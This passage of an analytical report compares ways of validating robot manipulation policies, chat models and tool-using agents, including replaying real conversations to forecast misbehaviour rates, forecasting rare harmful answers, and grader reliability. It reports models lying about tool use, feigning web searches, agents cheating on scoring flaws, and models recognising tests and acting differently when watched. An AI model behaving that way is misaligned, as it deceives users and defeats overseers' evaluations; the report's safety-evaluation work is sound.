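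The choice of objects may also have shifted the π0 estimate. With four positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. These figures are averages over 100 random selections, so an unlucky choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the gap. The extra objects were probably harder to grasp. If so, the correction would lower the estimate from about 0.83 to 0.78 because the mix of objects changed, even though the robot performed no worse. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

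Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, included a similar protocol in MetaFine, their framework for testing delicate manipulation. They scanned a real workspace, rebuilt it with Gaussian splatting and had two policies grasp a block shaped like the letter E. For each policy, they ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 paired trials. They ran 300 further real trials as a reference.

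| Policy | Success in each set, real trials only | Success in each set, corrected | Success in 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60% |

The standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes small samples much more stable.

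Their paired results don't support a gain of that size. The real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs for π0.5 and 15 of 60 for π0, so the correction should have made the estimates slightly worse. A corrected estimate from 20 pairs should have a standard error of about 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, compared with 10 and 11 for the real trials alone. For either policy, three sets would agree as closely as these did only about one time in 20, so the small spread is probably due in large part to luck. An adjustable weight, like β in Sim2Val, would have helped a little, cutting the variance by about 10% for π0.5 and 22% for π0.

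Robot testers have scales of difficulty for some conditions. In MetaFine's simulations, π0.5 operated a toggle in 79% of runs from the usual camera position, and in 71%, 49% and 38% as the viewpoint shifted further. A limit found on such a scale applies only to the policy tested. Under the harshest lighting, one policy still succeeded in 83% of runs, while another that had been nearly as good in normal light succeeded in 11%. Objects have no such scale, because no measurement ranks a tomato, a spoon and a toy kettle by difficulty.

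The success rate also depends on the definition of success. One policy in MetaFine grasped the object in 87% of runs, but grasped it by the part named in the instruction in only 49% of the same runs. A tester can easily resolve this by writing down which part counts and checking it on video. It is harder to establish how often each object and position occurs in real use. MetaFine fixes a public distribution of positions, which lets laboratories compare results, but a success rate under that distribution doesn't measure success in real kitchens.

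### Replaying conversations with a new model

Chatbot developers have plenty of field data, because production logs record millions of real conversations. But these logs show how the old model behaved, and developers want to know how the new one will behave before they release it. They usually test it on prompts written by people or programs instead. These prompts serve as a simulation of ordinary use, and they differ from it about as much as a simulated street differs from a real one.

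OpenAI has tried a method between the two. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model, the grader, check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour.
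4. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast, and after release apply the same grader to real conversations to see how good the forecast was.

The test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

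| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, but the behavior became more common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

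OpenAI's usual tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for those prompts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was a much stronger baseline. The replay's predictions were closer than that baseline's in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average, so the study's main hypothesis, which the group had registered in advance, failed.

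Williams and colleagues correctly point out that the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and that these categories matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. The group also improved its method after GPT-5.4 came out, so the new forecasts were not strictly made before release, though they were blind because the group froze them before looking at the outcomes.

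To find the source of the errors, the group replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the kind of conversation matched real use, and only the setup around the model differed. This isolated the sim-to-real gap, which accounted for the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The group suspects that the replay ran the model through different software from the live service, a problem it says it has since fixed.

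A developer can only make this check once the new model is in use. Before then, they can measure the gap with the old model and adjust the forecast to match, hoping that the gap carries over. This would have helped for harassment. The replayed rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, about a third below the real 56.0, and scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the real 63.4. For sexual content, the same adjustment lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

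Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may edit files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The tester can't restore all the affected files and outside systems to their original state, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees.

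A third model then judged which of two continuations of the same task was real and which was simulated. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator could consult the original task record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. The group had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell them apart.

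### Behaviour too rare for the sample

A replay can reveal only the behaviour that the sampled conversations provoke. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 10% chance of containing it. Even if a million replies contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, by the rule of three. A service that gives 100 million replies a day could therefore produce up to 300 failures daily.

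Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from a much smaller sample. They use the fact that a language model's answers are random, so the same query may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The share of harmful answers is the query's elicitation probability, *p*. Measuring *p* for a query is like measuring the safety margin in an encounter with a pedestrian. Two queries may both pass a single test, but one with *p* at 1 in 1,000 is much closer to failure than one at 1 in a billion.

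The forecast concerns the most dangerous query among the *n* that the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues convert each measured *p* into the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives the forecast.

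Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 5.2 for 10,000 and 3.9 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst of 1,000.

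Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a *p* of only 1 in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10%

The group tested the forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were that accurate. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more.

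This is the same kind of extrapolation as predicting crashes from near misses, but Jones and colleagues could check it because 90,000 queries are easy to run, while nobody can stage 90,000 crashes. Their check was fairly narrow, though. A language model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, so the small and large samples differed only in size, an assumption they state openly. The results support extrapolating to more queries of the same kind, but they give no evidence about real attackers, who may ask quite different things.

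### No rain gauge for text

An obvious objection to using these methods on language models is that text has no scale comparable to rainfall in mm/h. A developer can measure a conversation's length or sort it by topic, but a short message can be more dangerous than a long one, and there is no agreed unit for how difficult or provocative a request is. Without such a scale, developers can't state a numerical limit up to which a model is reliable.

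Elicitation probability ranks queries, but it is a property of the model's answers, so using it as a scale would be like ranking storms by how many pedestrians the detector missed in them. It helps predict how bad the worst query will be, but a chatbot can't use it to tell whether a new message is within its limits.

The objection matters much less when estimating an overall failure rate. The weighted sum over conditions needs groups of known frequency, but they don't have to be ordered. Replaying randomly chosen conversations doesn't require groups at all, because each kind of conversation appears in the sample roughly in proportion to how common it is.

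For agents, one candidate scale is how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses this scale to measure an agent's "time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is a failure envelope with *L* set at 50%, a much more lenient limit than anyone would accept for a pedestrian detector. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can also differ in many other ways. Still, task length can be measured, and a user can estimate it before handing over the work.

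### Users who adapt

The requests a language model receives can change when the model does, whereas rain does not change when a car gets a new detector. Users ask more of a model when it can do more, and people who want to misuse it look for whatever works. A forecast based on last month's conversations may therefore not match the mix of requests a new model receives.

This effect seems to have been modest between neighbouring versions. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, the change in conversations contributed less to the largest errors than the replay machinery did. They also found that the rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of that variation. Whatever the cause, Williams and colleagues suspect the most recent conversations make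 the best sample.

Predictions become less accurate when use changes more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. On average, the predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But in six categories connected with agents and tool use, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure can't be on the same scale as the factor of three, so its exact size means little. Larger errors in these categories do make sense, because few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, and the old conversations hardly test such tasks.

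The replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next. Adding rain to a recorded drive has the same limitation, because the detector's output can't change the car's path. In early experiments, the group found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. A simulated user would also introduce a new gap between simulation and reality, since somebody has to model how people react.

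Within a stable period, developers know better than rain testers how often each condition occurs, because their logs record use directly. But the logs in this study excluded business customers, users who had opted out, conversations with file attachments and everything sent through OpenAI's API. A failure rate measured on the remaining conversations may not hold for the excluded ones.

### What counts as a failure

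Deciding whether a model's answer is bad often takes more judgement than deciding whether a pedestrian is present. Jones and colleagues use three measures of a harmful answer: the probability of one particular harmful sentence, the probability of a keyword within that sentence, and the share of answers in which the keyword appears anywhere. The second gives higher elicitation probabilities than the first for the same model and queries, and the third would also count an answer that mentions the keyword only in a warning. With agents, the tester also has to decide how to count a run in which the agent reaches the goal by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting such runs as successes can lengthen the measured time horizon for the same agent and tasks.

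Choosing one definition and sticking to it makes the comparison between forecasts and outcomes fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. Williams and colleagues fixed the grader's instructions before making this comparison and used the same grader on both. If the grader overlooks half of all fabricated facts before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

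People can check the grader, and prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human labels they need. The human verdict corresponds to the field result, and the grader's verdict to the simulation result. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, described earlier, presents a method for doing this. The method can save many labels when misbehaviour is common, but for rare misbehaviour it has the same problem as a simulator when misses are rare.

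Suppose a model gives a million replies, 1,000 of them bad, and the grader flags 1,500, of which 900 are actually bad. Recall is 90% and precision is 60%, so by the earlier approximation ρ² is about 0.54, and the grader could in theory reduce the number of human labels needed by about half. But 2,000 randomly chosen replies would contain only about two bad ones, too few to estimate the correction. People could instead read all 1,500 flagged replies and a random 3,000 of the rest. If they found no bad replies among the 3,000, the upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged replies would be 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 hidden failures, more than the 900 the grader found.

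A fixed list of failures also misses whatever isn't on it. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and no existing category covered it. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search afterwards. For GPT-5.4 they found no new kind of misbehaviour, and they rule out any that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That limit assumes the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

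User responses are another source of evidence about failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from these responses. When a user objects to an answer, the log records the objection, whereas a missed pedestrian usually leaves no trace in the log. But a user who believes an invented fact has no reason to object.

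### Systems that recognise a test

A detector that fails in rain can't tell whether the rain is real or simulated, and it has no incentive to perform better in tests. Artefacts in simulated images may still affect its output. A language model, however, may be able to recognise a test and behave differently. If it does, more tests only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and judged whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. It labelled 99 to 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. Research groups had reported similar findings in 2025. The tests were recognizable largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

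A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. Without any prompting, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment in 27% of runs in one set of tests for scheming, about 1% of runs in tests for cheating, and about 0.02% of real conversations. When such thoughts appeared, graders more often judged that they had affected the model's behaviour in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. These figures depend on reasoning that researchers can read, and a model could take a test into account without writing it down.

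Replay avoids most of the problem because it uses real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same rate as for real ones. This answers the objection well for ordinary misbehaviour.

Paired tests, which compare a model's behaviour in matching invented and real situations, work less well for rare and severe misbehaviour. A tester who wants to see how a detector performs in a violent storm can turn up the sprinklers, and the detector responds as it would in any storm of that kind. But to see how a model behaves when it could, say, disable its own monitoring, the tester usually has to invent the situation, and invented situations are the kind that models recognise as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of such situations in real use but in 0.5% when it suspects a test. Ten thousand invented tests would give an estimate close to 0.5%. Paired tests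 would reveal the difference, but there are too few real situations of this kind to compare.

As a partial solution, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing real conversations that are more likely to provoke misbehaviour and correcting for that choice by importance sampling. This would find somewhat rarer failures without revealing to the model that it is being tested. It can't find failures that depend on abilities or tools no earlier model had, because earlier conversations don't contain them.

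### Which conditions hold

| Condition | Robot arms | Chat models | Agents that use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable conditions that order difficulty | In part: lighting and viewpoint, but not objects | Fails | In part: task length |
| Paired tests | Holds | In part: for a new model, only after release | In part: tool responses need simulating |
| Stable definition of failure | Holds once written down | In part: depends on a grader | In part: depends on how cheating counts |
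| Known frequency in use | In part: the tester usually sets it | Holds for recent, ordinary use | In part: new uses keep appearing |
| Same behaviour in both sources | Holds, apart from visual differences | Holds for replayed conversations, fails for many invented tests | In part: close to real use with good tool simulation, fails for many invented tests |

The methods carry over to robot arms with modest savings, mainly for policies that still fail fairly often. For chat models, a developer can estimate how common a known misbehaviour will be, usually to within a factor of two or three, but can't set an operating limit like 23 mm/h. The nearest equivalent is to block certain topics or tools, or to restrict who may use them. For agents, task length could serve as a scale, but any limit on it depends on how testers count runs in which the agent cheated.
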